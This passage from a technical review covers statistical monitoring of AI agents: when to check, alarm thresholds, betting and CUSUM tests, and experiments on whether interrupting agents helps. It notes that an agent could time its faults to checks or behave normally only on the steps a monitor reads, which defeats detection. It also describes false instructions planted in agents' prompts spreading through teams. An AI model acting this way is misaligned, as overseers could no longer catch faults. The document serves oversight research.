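
If the hourly loss grows exponentially at rate *a*, late detection costs far more and *T* has to be shorter. A fault that stays undetected for *s* hours then loses (*L*/*a*)(e^(*as*) − 1). Averaging this over the interval and minimising the total again gives

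(*aT* − 1)e^(*aT*) + 1 = *a*²*c*/(*λL*)

which reduces to the earlier formula when *a* is close to zero. With the same numbers as before:

| Growth of the hourly loss | Best interval | Cost per hour at the best interval | Cost per hour if checks stay 12.6 h apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.6 h | $3.16 | $3.16 |
| Doubles every 7 h (*a* = 0.1) | 9.2 h | $3.80 | $4.10 |
| Doubles every 1.4 h (*a* = 0.5) | 5.0 h | $5.70 | $45 |

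Slow growth in losses barely changes the best schedule, but when growth is fast compared with the interval, keeping the old schedule costs about eight times as much as using the best one. When losses grow, the best interval also depends on response delay. With constant losses, delay adds the same amount to the cost of every schedule, so the best interval stays the same. With *a* = 0.5, a response delay of two hours multiplies the loss by e (about 2.7) and shortens the best interval from 5.0 to 3.9 hours.

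### The probability at which acting pays

Suppose an intervention costs *D* in disrupted work and avoids a loss of *B* if the fault is real. If the probability of a fault is *p*, acting saves *pB* on average and costs *D*, so it pays when

*p* > *D*/*B*

If pausing an agent costs $50 and avoids a $1,000 loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of that loss is above 5%. If shutting the agent down costs $400, the probability must be above 40%. Each intervention therefore has its own threshold, and the same evidence can justify a pause but not a shutdown.

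The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common faults are as well as on the quality of the monitor. If a fault is present at 1% of checks, and the monitor catches 90% of faults but also raises an alarm on 5% of checks where there is no fault, only 15% of alarms are real. In the example, the operator should respond to an alarm by pausing the agent and investigating, and shut it down only if the investigation raises the probability of a fault above 40%.

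*B* also depends on whether the intervention works, since a correct alarm avoids no loss if the correction fails. If rescuing a run gains as much as spoiling one loses, intervening is worthwhile when *p* × recovery rate exceeds (1 − *p*) × disruption rate. A recovery rate of 30% and a disruption rate of 20% give a threshold of 40%. In the earlier example, 40 of 100 runs would have failed, so intervening in all of them left the number of successes unchanged.

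The ratio *D*/*B* applies when the operator must act now or never. Veeravalli and Banerjee set out the calculation for an operator who can wait for another reading. The calculation assigns a loss to each false alarm and each period of delay, then compares the loss from raising an alarm now with the expected loss from continuing. The best policy is again to act once the probability of a fault reaches a threshold. That threshold is usually higher than *D*/*B*, because the next reading may remove the suspicion before much harm occurs.

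### Repeated looks at the same data

An operator without a model of the fault may run an ordinary significance test on all the data so far, every day, and raise an alarm when the result passes the 5% level. That 5% applies to one test at a time fixed in advance, and each further look raises the probability of a false alarm. For normally distributed readings and equally spaced looks, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 8% after two looks, 14% after five, 19% after ten and 37% after a hundred. Without a fault, the sum of *n* readings varies by about √*n*, and the test raises an alarm when the sum exceeds 1.96√*n*. A random walk eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of √*n*, so an operator who keeps looking is certain to get a false alarm.

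Tests based on betting allow any number of looks. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each reading, at odds that would be fair if there were no fault. Suppose a warning light comes on at 10% of steps without a fault and 40% of steps after one. A suitable bet multiplies the money by 0.4/0.1 = 4 when the light comes on and by 0.6/0.9 = 2/3 when it stays off. Without a fault, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bets make no gain on average.

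The operator raises an alarm when the money reaches 1/*α*, which is 20 units for *α* = 5%. If the work is sound, the bets are fair, so a bettor who starts with 1 unit and stops at 20 can't have more than 1 unit on average. A false-alarm probability above 5% would push that average above 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit, so the probability is at most 5% over the entire run, however often the operator looks. If a fault is present from the start, the money grows by about 37% per step and reaches 20 units in about ten steps.

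The logarithm of the bettor's money is the CUSUM total without the reset at zero. After 50 sound steps the bettor has typically lost nearly all the money, so a fault that starts then takes about 46 steps to trigger the alarm instead of ten. CUSUM avoids this loss, but it limits only the rate of false alarms, so it will eventually raise one. A betting test is therefore suited to judging whether a whole run is going badly, and CUSUM to monitoring a service that runs for months and may break at any time.

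Choosing which cases to inspect also affects how fast evidence builds up. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses betting to estimate a model's accuracy from a sample of questions. When the sampling rule gives some questions a very small chance of being selected, only small bets are valid, so evidence builds up more slowly.

### A betting rule for stopping coding agents

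Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, apply this kind of test to agents. At every step, their monitor checks the trajectory so far against several rules and fires if any of them is true. Each rule combines one or more simple conditions, such as "at least eight repeated failed actions in the last 50 steps". A language model proposed types of conditions, and a program varied their limits and added their opposites, producing 5,356 candidate conditions.

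A search program then looked for a combination of rules that separates successful from failed training runs. From step 50 onwards, it tracked the share of steps so far on which the monitor had fired in each run. The best combination had seven rules. In about 90% of the successful runs the share never rose above 68%, and in about 40% of the failed runs it never fell below 88%. Chen and colleagues set the reference for the bets at the midpoint, 78%.

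With their settings, the evidence is multiplied by 1.066 at each step when the monitor fires and by 0.768 at each step when it doesn't. The system stops the agent if the evidence reaches 100 at any step from 50 to 500. One step without an alarm cancels about four steps with one, so the evidence grows over time only if the monitor fires on more than 81% of steps. Even a monitor that fires at every step needs 73 steps to reach 100, and most of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied had ended by then.

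The basic guarantee is that a fixed monitor has at most an *ε* + *α* chance of wrongly stopping a successful run, provided that at most a share *ε* of successful runs have an expected firing rate above the reference. A second theorem covers a monitor learned from data, without requiring independent runs or a separate set of runs for calibration. It assumes that a new run is exchangeable with the training runs that had the same outcome, meaning that shuffling them would not change any probabilities. It also assumes that swapping some training runs for others would change the monitor's expected firing rates only slightly.

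The resulting limit on wrongful stops has one part that comes from learning and another that depends on *α*. In the paper's illustration, a learning part of 2% gives a total of at most 3% with *α* = 1% and 7% with *α* = 5%. The experiment had only 34 successful training runs. With that number, the theorem gives a learning part of roughly 25% at 90% confidence, even if learning is perfectly stable, so it guarantees little about this monitor.

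Chen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real bugs in public software, using an agent based on the small model Ministral 3 8B. They learned the rules from 180 runs and evaluated them on the other 120, comparing each decision with how the run ended when left alone:

| | Would have failed | Would have succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stopped | 29 | 3 |
| Left running | 69 | 19 |

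The monitor caught 29.6% of the failures and wrongly stopped 13.6% of the successes, compared with 2.9% in training. It saved 34.5% of the tokens, the units of text that determine the cost of running a model. The success rate among runs that continued was 21.6%, up from 18.3% without the monitor. The number of solved bugs fell from 22 to 19, which is a loss for someone who needs these particular bugs fixed. But tokens per solved bug fell by 24%, so the monitor is useful to someone with a fixed budget and plenty of other bugs to work on.

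The evaluation is also small. Stopping 32 of the 120 runs at random would stop three or fewer of the successful runs about 10% of the time, so this result alone is weak evidence that the rules distinguish good runs from bad ones.

In one wrongly stopped run, the agent had already made the file permissions consistent, as the task required, but two rules kept firing. In a rightly stopped run, the agent repeatedly tried to replace a piece of text that wasn't there. The monitor fired at each of the first 73 steps in both runs, so the evidence was identical. Some rules also have little to do with visible trouble. One fires whenever the agent had made fewer than three edits as of eight steps earlier, so it fires at the start of every run. These rules are readable, but they don't necessarily describe the cause of failure.

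The experiment tested only stopping. Chen and colleagues suggest that an alarm could instead trigger a switch to a stronger model or a new plan, but their guarantees don't cover whether this would help.

### Assumptions that fail for AI agents

Basic CUSUM requires the distributions of both healthy and faulty readings. Operators can estimate the first from past runs, but they have no past data on a new kind of fault. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) fits its CUSUM alarms to healthy runs only and measures how surprising each new reading is. Its tests use four kinds of deliberately inserted fault that a program can verify, which the paper describes as a narrow sample of agent failures.

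A wrong guess about the fault can make CUSUM very slow. The rule tuned to a shift of 1 subtracts 0.5 from each reading, so if the real shift is 0.3, the total falls by 0.2 per reading on average and reaches the threshold only by chance. With a threshold of *b* = 6.9, an alarm takes about 260 readings, compared with 14 when the shift is 1. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that earlier analyses of a wrongly tuned CUSUM mostly assume that the total still rises after the fault.

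A monitor can learn the pattern of faults while it runs, but this takes time. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) gives the example of a grid where wind makes a move to the right more likely than the model predicts. A monitor that learns a separate bet for each cell has to learn the effect of the same wind again in every cell. Simpler bets take less time to learn but may leave out the detail that reveals the fault.

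Even a trained detector can take far longer than the theoretical minimum to raise an alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) calculates a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens for detecting the start of made-up content in a model's answer, at a 1% false alarm rate. The paper's own CUSUM detector took 11 to 13 tokens, counting only the cases it caught.

The basic theory also assumes that readings are independent, but each step of an agent depends on earlier ones. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to earlier answers and that tools create feedback loops. Suppose an agent runs every test twice, so that the warning light in the betting example gives each reading twice. The multipliers for a pair become 16 and 0.44, and their average in sound work is 0.1 × 16 + 0.9 × 0.44 = 2. The expected evidence of a fault then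 doubles with every pair, although nothing is wrong. Dependence does not cause this problem if the odds are fair given everything that has already happened, but setting such odds requires a good model of the agent's normal behaviour. A model update can change that behaviour, and Xie notes that the operator may then have to rebuild the calibration.

Agents also work at different speeds, and CUSUM counts readings rather than elapsed time. One false alarm per 1,000 steps means one every 17 minutes for an agent that takes a step each second, and one a week for an agent that takes a step every ten minutes. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) finds the opposite problem in monitors that give evidence less weight as time passes. A decay rate that works at one pace can fail at another, and the time between agents' actions varies by orders of magnitude across deployments.

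The third assumption is that a fault doesn't react to the monitor. According to *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009), Lorden's criterion suits cases where the start of the change depends on earlier readings, so it covers an agent that waits for a favourable moment to misbehave. The inspection formula doesn't cover such an agent. If faults always start just after a check, they stay undetected for *T* hours instead of *T*/2, and the best interval in the first example falls from 12.6 to 8.9 hours. Checks at unpredictable times with the same average spacing remove any advantage from timing a fault, because the expected wait is then *T* whenever the fault starts, but the total cost rises from $3.16 to $4.47 per hour.

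Lorden's criterion still assumes that faulty readings look different from sound ones. If an agent can tell which steps a monitor reads and behaves normally on those, faulty and sound readings have the same distribution and *I* is zero. The predicted delay is then infinite, whatever the threshold or interval, so the operator needs a signal that the agent can't recognise or control.

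## Experiments: does acting on an alarm help?

A correct alarm is useful only if the response to it improves the outcome. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Intervention Paradox* by running three agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor that could interrupt them. The monitor predicted failure well, but acting on its alarms usually made results worse. On one set of questions, it cut one agent's success rate from 64% to 38%.

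### An accurate monitor that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues trained the monitor, a small language model they call a critic, on 7,636 steps from agents' runs. Each step's label gave only the final outcome of its run, so the critic learned which runs tend to fail rather than which action was the mistake. On new tasks it reached an AUROC of 0.94. AUROC is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failing case a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

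The system intervened when the critic put the chance of failure above 60%. In the rollback version, it undid the agent's last action, restored the environment and let the agent try again. In the append version, it left the action in place but told the agent that the action might lead to failure and should be reconsidered. Each run allowed 15 actions and three interventions. Vasudev and colleagues tried both versions with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, rescaled to match actual failure rates more closely.

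They used 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several documents, 30 assistant tasks from GAIA, which involve web searches and other tools, and 202 simulated household tasks from ALFWorld. The table gives average success rates:

| Benchmark | Agent | No critic | Best of four variants | Worst of four variants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
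| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

MiniMax lost at least 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA with every variant. GAIA has so few tasks that differences of less than about 12 points could be due to chance. The only statistically significant gain was Qwen's 2.8 points on ALFWorld, where agents rarely succeed on their own.

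### Rescued runs and spoiled runs

In one set of 100 HotPotQA runs with Qwen, the outcomes with and without the critic compare as follows:

| | Failed with the critic | Succeeded with the critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed without it | 35 | 7 |
| Succeeded without it | 11 | 47 |

The interventions rescued 7 runs and spoiled 11, so the success rate fell from 58% to 54%. The recovery rate *r* was 7/42, or 17%, and the disruption rate *d* was 11/58, or 19%.

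If a share *p* of tasks would fail when left alone, the change in the success rate is the share of runs rescued minus the share spoiled:

change = *p* · *r* − (1 − *p*) · *d*

This is positive when *pr* > *d* − *pd*. Moving the terms with *p* to the left gives *p*(*r* + *d*) > *d*, so intervening helps when

*p* > *d*/(*r* + *d*)

In the Qwen example the threshold is 0.19/(0.17 + 0.19), or 53%, and only 42% of the runs would have failed.

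The critic's accuracy affects the formula only indirectly. It influences *d*, since a critic that never interrupts a sound run can't spoil one. But both rates also depend on what the agent does after an interruption, which a test of prediction alone doesn't measure.

### The 50-task pilot

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring *p*, *r* and *d* on 50 to 100 tasks before switching an intervention on. In their 50-task ALFWorld pilot, Qwen failed 89% of the time when left alone, and rollback had a recovery rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. The threshold is 0.56/(0.12 + 0.56), or 82%. As 89% is above that, intervening should help, and with the unrounded failure rate of 89.3% the formula gives

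0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 = 0.047

or 4.7 points, which is also the gain that the pilot recorded. Rollback spoiled more than half of the runs that would have succeeded and still helped, because there were so few of them. The percentages fit 150 runs, three per task, in which it rescued 16 of 134 failures and spoiled 9 of 16 successes.

The paper also uses the shorthand that intervention helps when *d*/*r* is below 1. This is correct if *d* and *r* are numbers of runs, since 9 spoiled runs divided by 16 rescued ones is 0.56. But the paper defines *d* and *r* as rates, and 56% divided by 12% is 4.7, so the shorthand would wrongly imply that intervention doesn't help on ALFWorld. Multiplying the ratio of rates by (1 − *p*)/*p*, the number of would-be successes per would-be failure, gives the ratio of counts, so the two ratios are equal only when half the runs would fail.

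A pilot this small can reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but it provides little evidence about small gains. With only 16 would-be successes, the true disruption rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 77%. If rollback made no difference on average, a split at least as favourable as 16 to 9 would still occur 11% of the time. On the full set of 202 tasks, rollback gained only one or two points. Appending a warning gained the most, the 2.8 points in the table (*p*-value 0.014), but Vasudev and colleagues treat this as a sign of the effect's direction because the study could reliably detect only changes of about 4 points or more.

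They also checked the pilot's prediction only on the benchmark it came from. The formula just combines the measured rates, so it always gives the right answer for the runs that supplied them. It is uncertain whether those rates will hold for later tasks.

Some of the paper's published rates don't fit its results. Its combined totals for HotPotQA and GAIA list 61 rescued and 62 spoiled runs for MiniMax, which would leave the success rate almost unchanged and give a disruption rate of 35%. But MiniMax's success rate fell from 64% to 38%, so at least 41% of would-be successes were lost. For GLM, the totals list 58 rescued and 13 spoiled runs, which would be a clear gain, but the results show no gain. The measured success rates are therefore better evidence than these totals.

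### Why the interruptions did harm

Vasudev and colleagues compared the critic with simpler rules for when to roll back, using Qwen on HotPotQA:

| Rule | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Never intervene | 57.0% |
| At random, on half of the steps | 41.7% |
| At random, on a fifth of the steps | 48.3% |
| At random, as often as the critic does | 49.0% |
| Critic, above 60% | 51.0% |
| Critic, above 70% | 54.0% |
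| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |

The critic did only 2 points better than random interruptions at the same rate, so most of the harm came from interrupting at all. No threshold between 40% and 90% brought the success rate back to 57%. A critic 23 times larger, with 14 billion parameters, predicted failure no better than the small one. Adding an explanation written by the agent's own model to the warning raised Qwen's success rate from 49.7% to 54.0% but lowered MiniMax's from 36.7% to 24.7%.

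According to the paper, every spoiled run failed because the critic intervened in the first two steps, on a task the agent would otherwise have got right almost at once. In one run, the agent had to name the star of the television series *Roseanne* who appears in the film *Scream 2*. It knew the answer immediately, but the critic interrupted, so it started a search. The critic interrupted that too, and the agent ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax on HotPotQA, the share of runs that ended without an answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

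Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps. This suits tasks where the agent's first answer is often right, but it doesn't fully solve the problem even there, because intervening only after step 5 still lowered performance on HotPotQA by 4 points. On ALFWorld, the same delay removed the whole gain.

It is unclear why MiniMax's performance fell so much more than GLM's. The paper notes that calibration cut the number of interventions on GLM from 2.5 to 0.7 per task but barely changed it for MiniMax. However, GLM's score on HotPotQA also stayed at 70.3% under rollback without calibration, so the number of interventions can't be the whole explanation.

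Even perfect prediction would have gained little. If the system intervened only in runs that were going to fail, *d* would be zero and the gain would be *p* · *r*. Vasudev and colleagues estimate this gain at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax on HotPotQA. Letting the agent finish the task twice and always picking the better result would gain 11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points respectively, but this also assumes perfect judgement and requires two full runs of a task that can safely be repeated.

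The study reports no control group of plain reruns, so some of the rescued and spoiled runs may reflect chance differences between two attempts. If the second estimate is right and a second run would solve another 11 of 100 questions for Qwen, simply rerunning the agent would rescue about 26% of its failures, compared with 17% for the critic in the worked example.

### Robots and the price of a false alarm

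In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by restarting runs many times from the same moment. They studied OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, two models that turn camera images and an instruction in everyday language into movements of a simulated robot arm. During each run, a program saved the complete state of the robot, the objects and the model every 8 or 10 steps. They then restored each saved state and let the robot either carry on or first go through a fixed recovery routine, in which it froze, released the object if necessary and drew back. They ran 128,340 of these continuations from 1,562 original runs.

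In the main test of OpenVLA-OFT, 66 runs failed. Only 14 of them contained a saved moment from which carrying on had at least an even chance of success. With the recovery routine as an option, that number rose to 34. Whether a failing run can still be rescued therefore depends on the available response as well as on when the alarm comes. But on a version of the robot that the researchers had weakened by adding noise to its movements, the routine reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

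They also calculated the cost of stopping the robot and starting again, counting a reset as 1 and the time for a typical successful run as 0.1. Every failed run in their data reached the limit of 220 steps and needed a reset anyway. A correct alarm therefore saves only the remaining time, while a false alarm ends a run that would have succeeded and adds a reset and a new attempt.

Suppose a share *p* of runs fail, the monitor catches a share *h* of those, and each catch saves *s*. The monitor also stops a share *f* of the successful runs, at a cost of *k* each. Acting on the alarms pays when *p* · *h* · *s* > (1 − *p*) · *f* · *k*, so the false-alarm rate must satisfy

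*f* < *p* · *h* · *s* / [(1 − *p*) · *k*]

One simple monitor raises an alarm when the robot's hand has hardly moved for some time. With OpenVLA-OFT, 13.7% of runs failed, and the monitor detected 87.9% of these failures, at step 133 on average. Stopping a failing run then saved 87 steps, the equivalent of 0.09 resets, while a false alarm wasted the equivalent of 1.24 resets. Acting on the alarms would therefore have helped only if the false-alarm rate had been below 1.0%, but it was 7.25%. Acting on them used the equivalent of 0.084 more resets per completed task, an increase of 28%. Even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would help only if its false-alarm rate were below about 3%.

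The monitors looked much better on standard measures than in tests of intervention. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues applied five measures of detection and timing to 15 combinations of monitor and test set, and 61 of the 75 results were favourable. But in all 15, acting on the alarms showed no reliable saving over never intervening. One reason is that the failures all lasted 220 steps, so counting steps alone separated them perfectly from successes (AUROC 1.000). When the researchers scored only the early part of each run, the hand-movement monitor's AUROC fell from 0.979 to 0.637. Another reason is that alarm thresholds transferred badly. A monitor that reads the robot model's internal signals was set for 5% false alarms but produced 26.5% on new tasks.

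The same type of monitor did help in three of six evaluations on the weakened robots. The largest benefit was 0.043 resets per completed task, on a robot that failed 34% of the time. When failures are more frequent, a monitor can raise more false alarms and still help, as the inequality predicts. Sending alarms to the recovery routine instead of a reset cut the overhead by a factor of 3 to 13, but still produced no reliable benefit with the stronger robots.

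### Responses that worked better

Both preprints tested deliberately simple responses. Other experiments found that more careful ones helped, even for agents that usually succeed. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) stopped coding agents that seemed likely to fail and restarted the same model with an empty conversation. The new run could look at the earlier run's code changes and use or ignore them. This raised the share of software bugs solved from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting without the old changes raised it to 66.8%.

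The monitor's settings allowed it to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded. A stopped run may still succeed after a restart, so the disruption rate can be much lower than the false-alarm rate. With a false-alarm target of 10%, three models gained 3 to 4 points and used 20.5% to 36.9% more tokens because of the retries.

The form of a correction can matter as much as its content. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) studied what agents do after a tool reports an error they can't fix, such as a missing permission. With no intervention, Llama-3.3-70B rightly stopped in 95% of cases. When the system deleted the failed call from the conversation and added a note about it to the user's earlier message, the model stopped in only 2%. When the system kept the failed call and put the same note in a new message, the model stopped in all cases.

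On one benchmark, the new-message version raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for small models and 10.5 for larger ones, and did no detectable harm where nothing had failed. On another, it made no measurable difference. This kind of intervention follows an error message, so it seldom interrupts work that is going well.

A monitor can also learn to predict whether help will work. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) restored each ALFWorld situation to try continuing, handing over to an expert and giving up from the same point. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing over was best in 46% of cases and giving up in 48%, and no threshold on the risk score could separate the two groups.

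They then trained a controller on the results of interventions and compared it with one that responded to predicted failure, using GPT-5.4 as the expert on 300 new tasks. The controller trained on interventions handed over 35% of tasks and succeeded on 45%, while the other handed over 48% and succeeded on 37%. The gains came mostly from ALFWorld and were small on two sets of reasoning questions. Even on ALFWorld, the better controller scored only 0.03 points more than it would have by immediately giving up on every task, with a success earning 1 point and a failure losing 1.

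There is less evidence from everyday use. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic guidance for coding agents at Meta for 15 days, with half of the traffic as a control group. The share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%, and engineers stepped in 4.2% less often. The study didn't measure whether the agents completed more tasks correctly. It also reports that 90% of agents recovered after a single intervention, but it counted an agent as recovered if a language model detected no repeat of the flagged behaviour in the next 15 steps. Some of those agents would have corrected themselves anyway.

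### Rare and severe harms

Most of these experiments treat a failed task as the worst outcome, and *RESCUE* counts only lost time and resets. A leaked customer database is a different kind of loss. If preventing a fault is worth *B* and spoiling a sound run costs *D*, intervening pays when *p* · *r* · *B* > (1 − *p*) · *d* · *D*, or

*B*/*D* > (1 − *p*) · *d* / (*p* · *r*)

Suppose a severe fault occurs in one run in 10,000, and a monitor catches 90% of these faults but also raises an alarm in 1% of fault-free runs. About 0.9% of its alarms are then real, so *p* is 0.009 when the operator has to decide. With the recovery and disruption rates from the ALFWorld pilot, acting on every alarm does more good than harm if one fault is worse than about 520 spoiled tasks. A large data leak could easily be that harmful, unlike a wrong answer to a trivia question.

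A severe response may then be better than a mild one. If a shutdown always prevents the harm and always ruins the task, both rates are 100% and the limit falls to about 110 spoiled tasks. A test that counts only completed tasks could never show a benefit from the same shutdown, because it never turns a failure into a success.

Even modest damage would change the result for the robot that barely moves its hand. If each undetected failure also caused damage equivalent to 0.6 resets, and the alarm came early enough to prevent it, the monitor would break even despite its 7.25% false-alarm rate. A drop in task success is therefore weak evidence against a safeguard meant for severe harm, but the experiments give a reason to test the response as well as the alarm.

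A 50-task pilot can show how much a safeguard against rare, severe faults disrupts normal work, but it is too small to show how often the safeguard prevents harm. If one run in 10,000 has a severe fault, there is a 99.5% chance that 50 ordinary runs contain none. To measure prevention, operators have to plant faults in a test environment, and planted faults may be easier to stop than real ones. Disruption matters even when the potential harm is severe, because users who lose too much work to false alarms may switch the safeguard off.

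## Experiments: acting early, acting late and waiting for self-recovery

An operator who spots a mistake can correct it immediately or give the agent a few steps to correct it itself. Experiments support both choices. Language models recover from wrong reasoning far more often near the start of a problem than near the end, and a false claim can reach a whole team of agents within a few rounds. But agents fix about half of their own errors, usually within a few steps. The findings conflict partly because "early" can mean early in the task or soon after the error.

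### Recovering from wrong reasoning

*Search for Truth from Reasoning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied language models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on maths problems. The researchers took chains of reasoning that had ended in a wrong answer, divided each into five parts and continued the reasoning several times from points in each part. A point counted as recoverable if at least one continuation reached the right answer. The share of recoverable points fell from 62.9% in the first part to 24.9% in the last.

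The proposed cause is entrenchment. A language model generates each word based on everything written so far, so a long passage built on a mistake makes similar text more likely to follow. In one problem about the tangents of three angles, a model began using decimal approximations and ended near 45.8. A standard identity gives the exact answer, 46, in one line, but the model would have had to find it before it started calculating.

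The model's uncertainty mattered at least as much as its position. Wang and colleagues measured uncertainty as entropy, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next words. At most 12.3% of low-entropy points were recoverable, compared with 58.3% of high-entropy ones.

These rates are weaker evidence about intervention than they seem. The main text describes the continuations as ordinary random sampling, but a figure caption attributes the recoveries to editing the model's internal states. The percentages may therefore show how often the model could have found the answer unaided. Counting a point as recoverable after a single success also raises the rate. If there were ten attempts per point, as in the paper's training data, and all points were equally hard, a 9.4% chance of success per attempt would produce a rate of 62.9%. The measure also doesn't account for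 where the first mistake occurred. Some points in the first part probably come before it, and continuing from there is just another attempt at the problem.

The method that the paper builds on these findings, DynaSteer, does change internal states:

1. The model writes a candidate sentence, and the system calculates its average entropy.
2. If the entropy is in roughly the top fifth of values seen in training and the reasoning is still at an early stage, the system discards the sentence.
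3. The system shifts the model's internal activations in a direction associated with correct answers, and the model writes the sentence again.

To find that direction, Wang and colleagues generated ten continuations from each of many uncertain points in training problems. They kept only the points where all ten succeeded or all ten failed, and calculated the direction that best separated the two groups. On MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, DynaSteer raised the smallest model's score from 69.2% to 74.8% and the largest model's from 84.0% to 86.2%.

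They also removed the rule that limits edits to the early stage, which tests timing more directly. The smallest model's accuracy changed by less than one point on each of the five benchmarks, so the late edits neither helped nor harmed it much. But the extra text that the system generated for maths problems grew by 66% to 147%.

### How an error spreads through a team of agents

In a team of agents, a fault can grow because the agents read each other's messages and build on false claims in them. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like an infection. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on a particular false claim in round *t*. Then

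*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*)*s*ᵢ(*t*) + [1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)] × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))]

Here *β* is the chance that one agent's message passes the claim to a reader, and *δ* is the chance that an agent drops it. The product over every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads is the probability that none of them passes the claim to *i*.

In one arrangement, a coordinator exchanges messages with four workers who don't read each other's messages. The paper's best fit for this arrangement was *β* = 0.67 and *δ* = 0. If the coordinator starts with the false claim, the expected share of agents relying on it rises from 20% to 74% after one round and 91% after two. The fitted values come from tests with a meaningless codeword, so they measure how readily agents copy text, which may differ from how readily they accept an error.

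While few agents hold the claim, the product is close to 1 − *β*∑*s*ⱼ(*t*), and the model becomes linear. The claim then spreads if *βρ* > *δ*, where *ρ* is the largest eigenvalue, in absolute value, of the matrix recording who reads whom. For five agents, *ρ* is 2 with a coordinator and 4 if everyone reads everyone. The rule predicts spread only where claims can circulate, so in a one-way chain, where *ρ* is 0, it predicts that the claim will die out. In the paper's own chain test, however, the claim passed down the line and reached 92% of agents.

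Xie and colleagues then placed an outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's standing instructions, using teams of three or four agents in six software frameworks. In five frameworks every agent adopted the notice, and in the sixth 89.2% did. Including a reviewer in the team didn't reliably stop the spread. Standing instructions carry unusual authority, though. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result.

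How far a false claim spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks with a coordinator, a claim that started with the coordinator infected the whole team, while one that started with a worker produced infection rates of only 9.7% and 15.9%. An operator with limited time therefore gains most by checking the coordinator's messages.

The paper uses the term "consensus inertia" for a team's resistance to late correction. Once the requirements, the design and the code all rest on the same false assumption, someone who points out the error contradicts several documents that agree with each other.

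This explanation is plausible, but the experiment measures how many rounds of faulty work existed before an intervention, not how much the agents resisted correction. The average was 1.0 rounds for an intervention at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. That number would rise with delay even if the agents accepted every correction at once.

The evidence is better for stopping a claim before other agents read it. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims, checks them and returns rejected ones to the sender for rewriting. In tests with planted false claims, its strictest setting kept the error out of the final result in 94% of runs on average. When they kept the checks but removed the blocking, only 3.1% of runs ended without the error, against 2.2% with no protection. That version also used almost five times as many tokens as an unprotected team.

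### How often agents correct themselves

Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *When to Intervene?*, studied what happens when nobody intervenes. Their dataset, ReInBench, contains 1,259 records of agents using websites, office programs and other desktop software. Two language models marked the errors, and three researchers checked every mark. The dataset records when each error began, when the agent visibly noticed it and when its effect ended. Of 1,403 errors, the agents corrected 725, or 52%. In 172 of those cases, the agent never visibly noticed the error, and ordinary progress on the task resolved it.

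| Agent's model | Tasks | Runs | Errors | Self-recovered | Errors left per run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Desktop and browser | 304 | 588 | 45.6% | 1.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Desktop and browser | 339 | 343 | 65.9% | 0.35 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Desktop and browser | 343 | 271 | 60.9% | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 | Web | 273 | 201 | 32.8% | 0.49 |

Kimi corrected a smaller share of its errors than Sonnet 4.5 but left slightly fewer uncorrected per run because it made fewer errors overall. The GPT-5 figure isn't comparable with the others because that agent worked on different tasks. Its records also have no screenshots, so reviewers had less evidence that an error had been corrected.

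Recovery also depended on the combination of model and task. Duan and colleagues compared three desktop models on tasks that all three had attempted. Of the tasks where at least one model corrected all its errors, 53% had only one model that did so. An operator therefore can't assume that it is safe to leave a model alone on a task just because another model corrected its own errors there.

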